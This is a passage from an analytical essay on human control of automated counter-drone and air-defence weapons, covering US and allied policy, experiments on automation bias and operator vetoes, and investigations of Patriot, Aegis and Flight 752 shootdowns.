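Congress has so far focused on being notified when the senior review is waived. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and the defence act for 2026 requires the secretary to report each waiver to the defence committees within 30 days. The report must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to the text reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The requirement also applies to any directive that replaces the present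 one.

A supervised counter-drone gun that meets the conditions for local defence needs no waiver, so the committees would not learn about it through this duty. They might still learn about it from a separate annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which the department must submit until the end of 2029.

A Senate committee went further in the summer of 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). NOTUS reported that the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require reports to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. The full Senate had not yet debated the draft at the time of the NOTUS report.

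The draft repeats the directive's central phrase without defining it, so either an operator's approval or a commander's choice of settings could satisfy it. The incident reports might do more for counter-drone policy, because they would give Congress a record of wrongful engagements, and perhaps of near misses, without relying on journalists to uncover them.

### The counter-drone memoranda of autumn 2026

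While the directive awaited its update, Hegseth moved to speed up approval of counter-drone equipment. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memorandum dated 28 September and released on 2 October requires officials to treat delay in handling counter-drone requests as an operational risk. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, is to keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for weapon safety reviews.

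The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need. An official who refuses a request to use counter-drone equipment must send written reasons to the task force. The memorandum does not change existing rules on the operational use of the equipment. These details come from the department's announcement, reprinted as *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026).

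The memorandum does not give anyone new authority to fire, but it could affect automatic fire through the reviews. Sharing review results makes sense when two bases buy the same jammer for the same purpose, but less so when one base uses a gun in semi-automatic mode over a desert and another wants to use it in automatic mode beside a motorway. The words "configuration" and "use" should require a second review in that case, but only if officials recognise the new mode as a material change. Ten days may be enough to read a test report on how often the classifier confuses helicopters with drones, but would not be enough to commission the test.

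A corrected copy of the guidance followed on 5 November. It sends completed legal reviews to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel for a group of weapons programmes. It also removes a line that gave that deputy a role in coordinating a "fielding review", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The Pentagon did not explain the changes. They may be only administrative, but the lawyer who now forwards the reviews works for the task force, which is responsible for speeding up deployment.

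### Whether the definitions miss the command software

In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. For counter-drone systems, much of the difficulty is that the definitions concern the weapon, while the command software may make most of the decisions.

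In a hypothetical engagement at the depot, the software receives 40 tracks, discards 25 as birds, labels 12 of the rest hostile, ranks those 12 and recommends the gun for the first. The operator has five seconds and presses "approve". The gun is semi-autonomous because it fires only at a target that an operator has selected, even though the software determined which tracks the operator saw, their order and their labels. The 2023 text also excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which the 2012 version did not explicitly exclude.

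The definition of target selection adds to the uncertainty. In 2012, selecting a target meant determining that it was to be engaged, which describes the operator's button press quite well. In 2023, the definition became identifying a target for engagement, and the software does much of that in this example.

A good reply to this criticism is that the depot's software is part of the weapon and has to pass the same tests. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as the weapon together with the related equipment it needs to work. An Aegis ship, for example, would be tested with its computers. The directive also mentions software that identifies, cues and prioritises targets, and requires the operator to keep control over which targets are selected.

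The reply works best for software built into one weapon. FAAD C2 and similar programs serve many weapons and have other uses, such as warning troops. Each weapon may pass its own tests with clean target data without anyone testing how it behaves when the shared program mislabels a friendly drone. The UN experts faced the same problem when they discussed whether components must be "functionally integrated" or merely "operating together". In his letter, Senator Gallego asks separately about targeting recommendations from "AI-enabled decision support systems", which suggests he does not assume the directive covers them.

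### Drones near American bases

In peacetime, a base commander in the United States needs legal authority to act against a drone before choosing a mode of engagement. That authority comes mainly from section 130i of title 10 of the United States Code, which covers facilities and assets connected with nine kinds of mission, including nuclear deterrence, missile defence, the air defence of the United States and major test ranges. The secretary of defense must identify each protected site through a risk assessment, in consultation with the secretary of transportation.

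In *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found this arrangement poorly organised. Investigators visited ten sites where drones had intruded and interviewed officials from 31 defence organisations. They counted more than 20 policy documents, some of which contradicted one another. The policy office and the armed services kept separate lists of protected sites, and the lists did not match.

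A base with protected status still needed permission to use counter-drone equipment. Under a 2020 policy, it had to buy the equipment and test it in an operational setting before it could apply. The application had to include safety and legal assessments and evidence of coordination with outside agencies, including the aviation authority. A large share of bases had no approval.

All bases, whatever their status under section 130i, keep the right to defend themselves and nearby American forces against a hostile act or a clear show of hostile intent. A crew may therefore shoot down a drone that is about to bomb a base, even if the base is not on the lists. This right less clearly covers shooting down a drone that only loiters with a camera.

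Section 130i also limits who may act. The secretary can authorise members of the armed forces and the department's officers and civilian employees. Navy officials told the Inspector General that the guards at one Navy shipbuilding office were contractors and so could not legally operate counter-drone systems. If an automatic jammer were installed there, a contractor presumably could not switch it on.

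Guidance from December 2025 loosened some of these limits by letting commanders act beyond the fence line and counting unauthorised surveillance as a threat. The Department of War deliberately avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" and gave commanders 60 days to write procedures for their own bases. This suits manual and semi-automatic modes, but automatic mode needs the precise criteria that the guidance leaves out. A commander who wanted to use automatic mode would have to write those criteria locally, so guns at neighbouring bases could end up firing at different kinds of target.

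The armed forces also share airspace with civil agencies. In November 2026, five US federal departments agreed to coordinate counter-drone operations more closely, with a process for evaluating equipment before deployment, according to Singsit's (2026) *US agencies form 'whole-of-government' pact to counter drone threats*.

### Germany

German law has a much stronger presumption against using military force at home. The constitution lets the armed forces help the police in disasters and especially serious accidents, but generally leaves public safety to the police. In 2005, a new Aviation Security Act, written with the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind, allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft that someone was about to use to kill people.

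On 15 February 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the armed forces' power to shoot down an aircraft being used to attack people. It held that the state may not kill innocent passengers and crew to save people on the ground, because doing so treats them as mere objects and violates their human dignity. The court did not extend this objection to an aircraft carrying only the attackers or nobody at all. But it also held that the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use specifically military weapons in such an operation, which ruled out shooting down a drone as well.

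The court relaxed the second point in 2012 and accepted the use of military weapons in exceptional situations of catastrophic scale. The following year it held that the federal government as a whole must decide on a deployment in a disaster affecting more than one state, even when time is short. A quadcopter may arrive within 20 seconds, which is too little time for the cabinet to meet. In November 2025 the cabinet approved a bill to let the forces use weapons against drones when helping the police prevent an especially serious accident.

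The 2006 judgment makes the presence of people on board the decisive legal fact. It does not address automatic fire, and shooting down a light aircraft mistaken for a large drone would not be a deliberate sacrifice of the people in it. A German system with an automatic mode would still need to determine very reliably whether anyone is on board, but a small aeroplane with its transponder switched off can look much like a large drone on radar.

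### Britain, China and Israel

Britain's policy comes closest to the American one. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2022, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can mean supervising the system in real time or setting its limits beforehand. The ministry argued that requiring real-time supervision in every case could hamper operations. Its example was a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, whose defences may have to fire faster than a person can react. Like Montgomery's story of the American destroyer, this example gives less support to automatic fire against slow drones.

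In a 2022 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China called for a ban on "unacceptable" weapons, which it described by five features, including lethality, a complete absence of human control throughout the task and the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, an automatic gun with a working emergency stop would fall outside the proposed ban. China also said that people must be able to suspend acceptable weapons at any time. A gun left unattended overnight would probably not meet that condition, even if it had a stop button. The paper was a negotiating position and does not show what orders Chinese air-defence crews receive.

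Israel, which has long experience of automated air defence, has told the same talks that human judgement will always be part of the process. It counts judgement during design, programming, testing and approval, as well as in the decision to use the weapon. An Israeli commander could therefore meet this standard by activating a tested system for the night, without approving each interception.

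## Experiments on how operators supervise automated weapons

American, British and Israeli policies all rely on human judgement at some point, and experiments can test how good that judgement is when a machine does part of the work. Researchers often describe this division of work using the model in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, as with Patriot's separate mode settings for identification and engagement.

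The degrees come from a ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea machines. The last column of the table gives the nearest counter-drone mode.

| Level | What the computer does | Nearest counter-drone mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Manual |
| 2 to 4 | Offers every option, a short list or a single suggestion | Manual |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | Semi-automatic |
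| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time | Supervised automatic |
| 7 to 9 | Acts first, then informs the person always, on request or when it decides to | Unsupervised, unless someone can step in before the shot |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Unsupervised automatic |

Parasuraman and colleagues recommend judging automation first by how it affects people's mental workload and awareness of the situation, and by whether it makes them complacent or less skilled. The next criteria are its reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions.

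### Approving compared with vetoing

Researchers call approval "management by consent" and a veto "management by exception". Ruff and colleagues compared them in simulations where one person supervised up to four drones. In a 2002 study, people who approved each action performed best and understood the situation best, but a 2004 study found no difference, as Cummings and Mitchell recount in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*.

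Cummings and Mitchell ran their own experiment with simulated weapons. Twelve people, including students and military personnel, each supervised four drones on a mission against enemy air defences. The researchers gave them four kinds of help, with three people in each group:

- a timetable in text, with the participant arming and firing by hand
- the same information as a coloured timeline
- a timeline that also warned of busy periods and suggested changes
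- a timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the participant could veto for up to 30 seconds beforehand

Participants occasionally received a chat message cancelling a target. Those with automatic firing had to recognize when a later firing notice was for that target and veto the shot. A counter-drone supervisor would face a similar task after hearing on the radio that a rescue helicopter had taken off.

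Participants wrongly fired on eight targets, seven of them in the busier of their two half-hour sessions. The group with automatic firing made more of these errors than the two groups that fired by hand from a timeline. Cummings and Mitchell saw this as possible automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But the group that fired by hand from the text timetable also made more errors than those two groups, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. With three people per group, one careless participant could have produced the pattern.

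The automatic group scored highest on questions about what was happening at that moment, though this result was only marginally significant. They had fewer buttons to press and more time to look at the screen, but they were no better than the other groups at predicting what would happen next. A supervisor may therefore describe the situation correctly and still fail to veto a shot that should be stopped.

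The experiment had no version in which the computer fired after a person approved, so it does not compare a veto with semi-automatic mode. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) comes closer to that comparison. Twelve professional pilots in a flight simulator had to track, monitor and attack targets. In one version, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot released the weapon. In another, the computer also released the weapon. Pilots made larger tracking errors when they did the targeting by hand than in either automated version. This is good evidence that automating part of an attack frees attention for other work. However, the fully automated version involved no pilot input, so this experiment could not show how well pilots use a veto.

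Timing makes a veto hard to use. Dekker and Woods studied this problem in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, an experiment with working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers. The participants considered a future system in which aircraft choose their own paths and a controller steps in only when something goes wrong. A controller who steps in early has little evidence of a problem, but waiting for better evidence may leave too little time to solve it. A counter-drone supervisor with a few seconds for each veto has the same difficulty.

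### Overload and missed targets

In Cummings and Mitchell's quieter sessions, with seven unexpected events, participants managed well whichever kind of help they had. In the busier sessions, with 13 events, some became overwhelmed. One concentrated on two of the four drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to keep up with all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets. These are individual cases, but they suggest that crews should practise deciding what to neglect before they have to do so in an attack.

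Extra help could also make performance worse. The group warned of busy periods scored lowest in the busier sessions. The display highlighted possible problems 15 minutes ahead as strongly as those five minutes ahead, although the distant predictions were much less certain. Participants responded by repeatedly asking to postpone attacks, which added to their work. A counter-drone display that predicts the paths of 40 drones could cause similar problems if it shows every prediction as equally certain.

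### When the machine is wrong

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) includes an experiment in which 135 participants played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then returned without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, so its advice was worthless. The participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

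Participants' first answers were right 72% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58% of cases, and accuracy fell to 54%, little better than guessing. People who were less sure of their first answer changed it more often. Participants were also less willing to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that they took the simulated killing seriously.

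This design measured how far people relied on advice they could not check, since the marked image was no longer visible and they received no feedback on their performance. The results are weak evidence of how often a trained crew would follow bad advice, because the robot talked and gestured like a person and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real targeting.

People who can check advice seem to follow it less. Horowitz and Kahn tested this in 2022 with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then suggested an answer that was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their own.

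Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with a moderate level of knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most, changing their answer 25% of the time after AI advice. The figure was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more trusting before further training makes them more careful, although the study compared different people and did not train anyone.

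In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The main results cover the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%.

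Those percentages understate the problem because they also count rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These still count rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If their accuracy was similar in the main test, cadets gave up roughly a tenth of their right answers after wrong advice, and the public gave up about a third.

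Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably overstates distrust, so it doesn't show that distrust is a much bigger problem than overtrust. The study counted people as following advice only if they switched answers, so cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed would count as rejecting its advice. The analysis probably includes many such cadets, because its 516 cadet rounds are close to the 524 that the design should produce if every easier round with AI advice is included. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

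### Distrust, explanations and confidence

Better evidence of distrust comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel who used a replica of a real AI targeting aid. Participants were reluctant to accept its recommendations, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations reduced this reluctance and led to more thoughtful evaluations, according to the abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces.

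This is strong evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to AI, because the sample was large and had military experience. However, the participants were choosing targets for strikes, and a counter-drone crew usually has less time and less reason to fear killing someone. Accepting AI recommendations more often is also an improvement only when those recommendations are right.

People's written accounts of how they treat AI advice can differ from how they act on it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, no participant who received a robot's advice mentioned following it blindly, and several questioned whether a computer could understand morality. Holbrook and colleagues measured people's choices and found that they yielded to the AI's advice more often than not. A log of how often a crew rejected the machine's wrong proposals is therefore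 stronger evidence than the crew's assurance that it always checks the machine.

A label indicating that a system is reliable can mislead careful people. In the West Point experiment, some advisers were described as having undergone extensive testing and others as "still undergoing testing". Cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of suggestions from the well-tested advisers and 4.6% from the others, while the matched public sample hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Preferring tested equipment would be sensible in real life, but in this experiment both kinds of adviser were right equally often, so the label carried no useful information about accuracy. If a counter-drone system shows "95% hostile", it must be right about 95% of the time where the crew is using it, or the number will do harm.

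Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations of an AI system's reasoning can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. Designs work best when they make people think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently. For a counter-drone operator, a live camera picture may be more useful than a paragraph explaining the classifier's reasoning.

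### Rare failures and long watches

Most of these experiments use automation that fails far more often than an army would accept, because real failures may be too rare to study in a short session. If an AI made one mistake in every 1,000 decisions, an experiment with 135 people and 12 rounds each would contain only one or two mistakes. Researchers therefore supply bad advice in perhaps half the rounds. This gives them enough errors to count but removes the long run of correct answers that leads people to stop checking.

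People can become worse at catching a machine's errors when it performs well. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. When a classifier misidentifies a friendly drone, a crew that has watched it correctly identify 500 birds may therefore be less prepared than participants in a laboratory experiment where the computer errs every few minutes.

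The software may also fail to flag an approaching drone, and an operator who waits for alerts may not look for it. The aircraft-identification experiments did not test such errors of omission, because participants always gave their own answer before seeing any advice. Experience may not prevent these errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more susceptible to them than inexperienced ones.

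Long periods of watching make this harder. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Cummings and Mitchell's sessions lasted only half an hour each and kept participants busy, while the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. Neither reproduces the conditions several hours into a quiet night shift beside an automatic gun. A better test would use full shifts, with one or two unannounced failures at unpredictable times.

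Professionals doing their own jobs may check more carefully than volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of the studies it reviewed and none in another four. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had little stake in the answers. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks suited to their work. Soldiers have a strong stake in the result, but fear and fatigue could make them check less carefully, and desk experiments don't reproduce either condition very well.

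### New work on counter-drone consoles

The newest work specific to counter-drone operators is mostly about designing displays. In *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026) of Belgium's Royal Military Academy draw lessons from simulations, systems in use and European trials of equipment from several manufacturers. They recommend that:

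- selecting a track should point a camera at it with a single action
- the latest picture, recent movement and radio data should appear together
- old tracks should visibly fade, so that operators don't rely on stale positions
- alerts should show both how serious the threat is and how certain the system is
- the software should group repeated alerts for one track and limit how often they appear

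Doroftei and colleagues observed that operators verified targets faster and more confidently when the evidence was in one place. The paper is a synthesis rather than a controlled experiment, so it does not isolate how much each feature contributes, and it does not test whether operators approve fewer wrongful engagements. Its proposed measures include the time to acknowledge an alert and the time to verify a target. These should be useful for comparing consoles, but a buyer would also need to count wrong approvals, because operators can verify targets faster by checking them less carefully.

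*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on a related task. Ten employees of a defence company, none with military experience, protected a sensitive site using a drone, a patrol boat, guards and emergency services. They faced intruders, attacks and false alarms, with five threats in ten minutes in the easier sessions and 14 in the harder ones. In half the sessions, an assistant built on large language models suggested the next step and answered questions.

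The suggestions were credible, but Price and colleagues found that they did not measurably improve response times or how participants dealt with the threats. Participants used the assistant relatively little. It distracted them and worsened their perceptions of workload and usability, especially in the harder sessions. With only ten people, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The assistant ran on OpenAI models that are now well out of date, and each new suggestion took up to about ten seconds. A newer model should answer faster and make fewer mistakes, but the operator would still have to look away from the map to read its suggestions.

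### Training, displays and adjustable automation

The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, even after Kahn and colleagues allowed for age, sex, AI background and performance in practice, which suggests that training may help. But West Point selects its students, the cadets who took part were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the public. To isolate the effect of training, an army could divide similar crews at random, teach half of them with examples of the system's actual mistakes and test everyone on new ones. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), which draws on case studies of cars, airliners and air defence, recommends combining training with better design and procedures.

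The most promising change to displays is to give operators evidence they can check themselves. Comparing the robot experiment with the aircraft tests supports this indirectly, although the two differed in many other ways. A direct experiment would show one group only the classifier's label and another the label with a camera picture, with the same false-alarm rate for both. It should also impose a realistic deadline, because a picture is of little help if operators don't have time to interpret it.

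Some overloaded participants coped better by concentrating on fewer drones, which is part of the case for adjustable automation. A counter-drone system could reduce a supervisor's load by engaging clear tracks itself, within preset limits, and leaving the doubtful ones to the supervisor. Doroftei and colleagues suggest a milder version, a "focus mode" that temporarily filters the display around one important target. If the system also changes its firing mode, the supervisor must notice at once, because someone who believes the gun still needs approval to fire has no reason to hurry with a veto.

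## What accident investigations found

In 2003, a US Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot. Confusion about the system's mode contributed to the accident. An officer gave an order that was meant only to prepare the launchers, but the system was in automatic mode and fired. Investigations of such accidents cover trained crews who believe they are under attack, a situation that laboratory studies can't reproduce.

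### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot's main task in the invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. In a report summary, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged that the batteries destroyed eight of the nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably the ninth. The batteries also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

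The first loss was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. As the jet began its descent, the Patriot display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The system sent a coded challenge and received no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

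The British summary does not name the engagement mode, but it describes the crew launching the missile, which fits the CNAS account of a mode that required human approval. The Defense Science Board calls the wartime operating protocol "largely automatic", but that phrase could also describe a crew approving a target the computer had found and classified.

The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot. The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered such missiles worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the crew with a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The crew also lacked the codes for an unencrypted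 identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. A procedure existed for aircraft with failed transponders, but the airmen could not follow it without knowing about the failure.

Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board concluded that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous against a real anti-radiation missile, and the crew had little training in recognising false alarms.

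The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the investigation found that the crew had followed existing procedures. This is consistent with the British board's findings, because the board criticised the procedures themselves, among other factors.

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before the system fired again. Units left it in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley is a psychologist who led the US Army's research into operator vigilance after the two shootdowns.

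Then radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for the ballistic missile.

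The system selected the target and the director removed the last barrier to firing without realising it, so nobody had decided to shoot at an aircraft. The standby setting both prepared a launcher and permitted it to fire, so the same order could mean either. Semi-automatic mode would have been safer, because making a launcher ready in that mode doesn't also approve the shot.

The crew could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board of inquiry judged that there was enough evidence after the launch to do so, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers this unfair and a case of hindsight bias. The published accounts don't state how many seconds remained, so it is hard to judge whether the board or Hawley is right. But a director who had not meant to fire and trusted the missile track would have had to discover both the unintended launch and the false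 track in that time.

Accounts also differ on what the computer got wrong. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, and the Defense Science Board both say the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In the 2017 account, the original track did not correspond to any aircraft. Better identification of aircraft would help with the first error but might not help with the second.

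### Training and the unused minute

In the 2007 report, Hawley traces both shootings to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but developers did not fully correct the problem, and operator training did not cover it. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army trusted the system more while reducing its crews' training and experience.

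The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley had warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he had a stake in showing that the accidents were predictable. But the Defense Science Board also blamed training that taught operators to trust the software. It noted that the automatic protocol would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition sorties. The batteries had to avoid mistakenly firing on thousands of friendly flights for every missile they needed to stop.

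The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications and added checks to the chain of command. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when operators faced situations they hadn't practised.

Immediately after the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, imposed a stricter remedy. It barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to request permission, but no more came during the campaign, so the restriction's effect on defence against them remained unknown.

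### Aegis crews in 1988 and 2024

People have made similar mistakes when the machine's data were correct. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, ordered the crew to fire on the airliner, and all 290 people aboard died. The engagement was in effect manual, because the ship's Aegis combat system supplied information while people identified the target and decided to attack it.

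Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The airliner flew towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings. An operator had left a transponder query aimed at the airfield and probably picked up another aircraft's military code. The operator announced that the contact was an F-14 fighter. One officer suggested that it was a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the control room disputed the identification.

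In the last half-minute before Rogers decided, a member of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending. Aegis had correctly recorded it as climbing. The investigators could not explain the misreading, which three other crew members had shared.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation, placed the main responsibility on Iran and found that Rogers had acted reasonably. He thought the crew would have treated an unidentified aircraft on that course much as they treated an F-14, and that the false altitude report was probably not decisive.

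Crowe was not a detached reviewer. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he had told the public the airliner was diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its normal air corridor. The investigation contradicted all three statements. Crowe also recommended that Aegis show more clearly whether a contact was climbing or descending, which suggests that he thought altitude was relevant to such decisions.

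On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

The crew of USS Gettysburg mistook the Navy jets for anti-ship cruise missiles after a Houthi attack that came sooner than they expected. Investigators treated the launches as the captain's decision and judged it "wrong when measured against the totality of information available", according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Published accounts don't specify the Aegis mode or how long the captain had to decide.

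This time the equipment gave the crew an incomplete picture. The system that identifies friendly aircraft was faulty, and the jets appeared as unknown contacts. The watch that took over while the jets were returning did not know about the fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). The data link that shares aircraft positions had also failed for about three hours earlier in the evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

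The Navy's public summary gives a narrower explanation. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, but no equipment faults. The cruiser had spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the carrier group. But Navy officials told reporters that the identification problem affected other Aegis ships, and that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the accident.

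The crew and commanders also failed to stop the attack promptly. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit at about the time of the launches, according to Air Force Times (2025). The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes. The crew had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it. A faster order might not have saved the first jet, but it could have protected the others.

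### The airliner over Tehran

On 8 January 2020 an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian forces were expecting an American attack after firing missiles at bases in Iraq. The published evidence suggests that the system was in manual mode and that the operator identified the airliner as hostile and chose to fire. The unit fired about five minutes after take-off, so the operator had less time than that to decide.

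Someone had moved the unit without correctly realigning its radar. Iran first reported an error of 107 degrees, according to AIN (2020), while later accounts gave 105. The radar therefore showed the operator an airliner leaving the airport to the south-east as if it were approaching from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

According to Iran, the operator reported the target, but the message never reached the command centre. He fired without the approval that the rules required. Semi-automatic mode alone would not have prevented this, because it requires only the operator's approval, and he had already decided to fire. A lock that only the command centre could release would have prevented the launch.

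Iran blamed the alignment error, the failed message and the operator's decision. WGBH (2020) reports that Iran found the operator could still have prevented the disaster by recognising the aircraft as an airliner.

Canada, many of whose citizens and residents were on board, appointed its own forensic team. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) accepts that the operator probably mistook the airliner for a hostile target. But the forensic team found that he had probably failed to notice the misalignment for six hours, and it blamed the command above him for not detecting such a large error. The team lacked access to much of the evidence in Iran, so it could more easily check the Iranian account for gaps than establish what happened inside the unit.

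### A gun that nobody stopped

On 12 October 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an exercise at the Lohatla training area, killing nine soldiers and wounding more than a dozen. The accident is better evidence of how hard it can be to stop a weapon than of a robot weapon choosing to attack people. Writers often cite it as a case of the latter, but the public evidence doesn't support that description.

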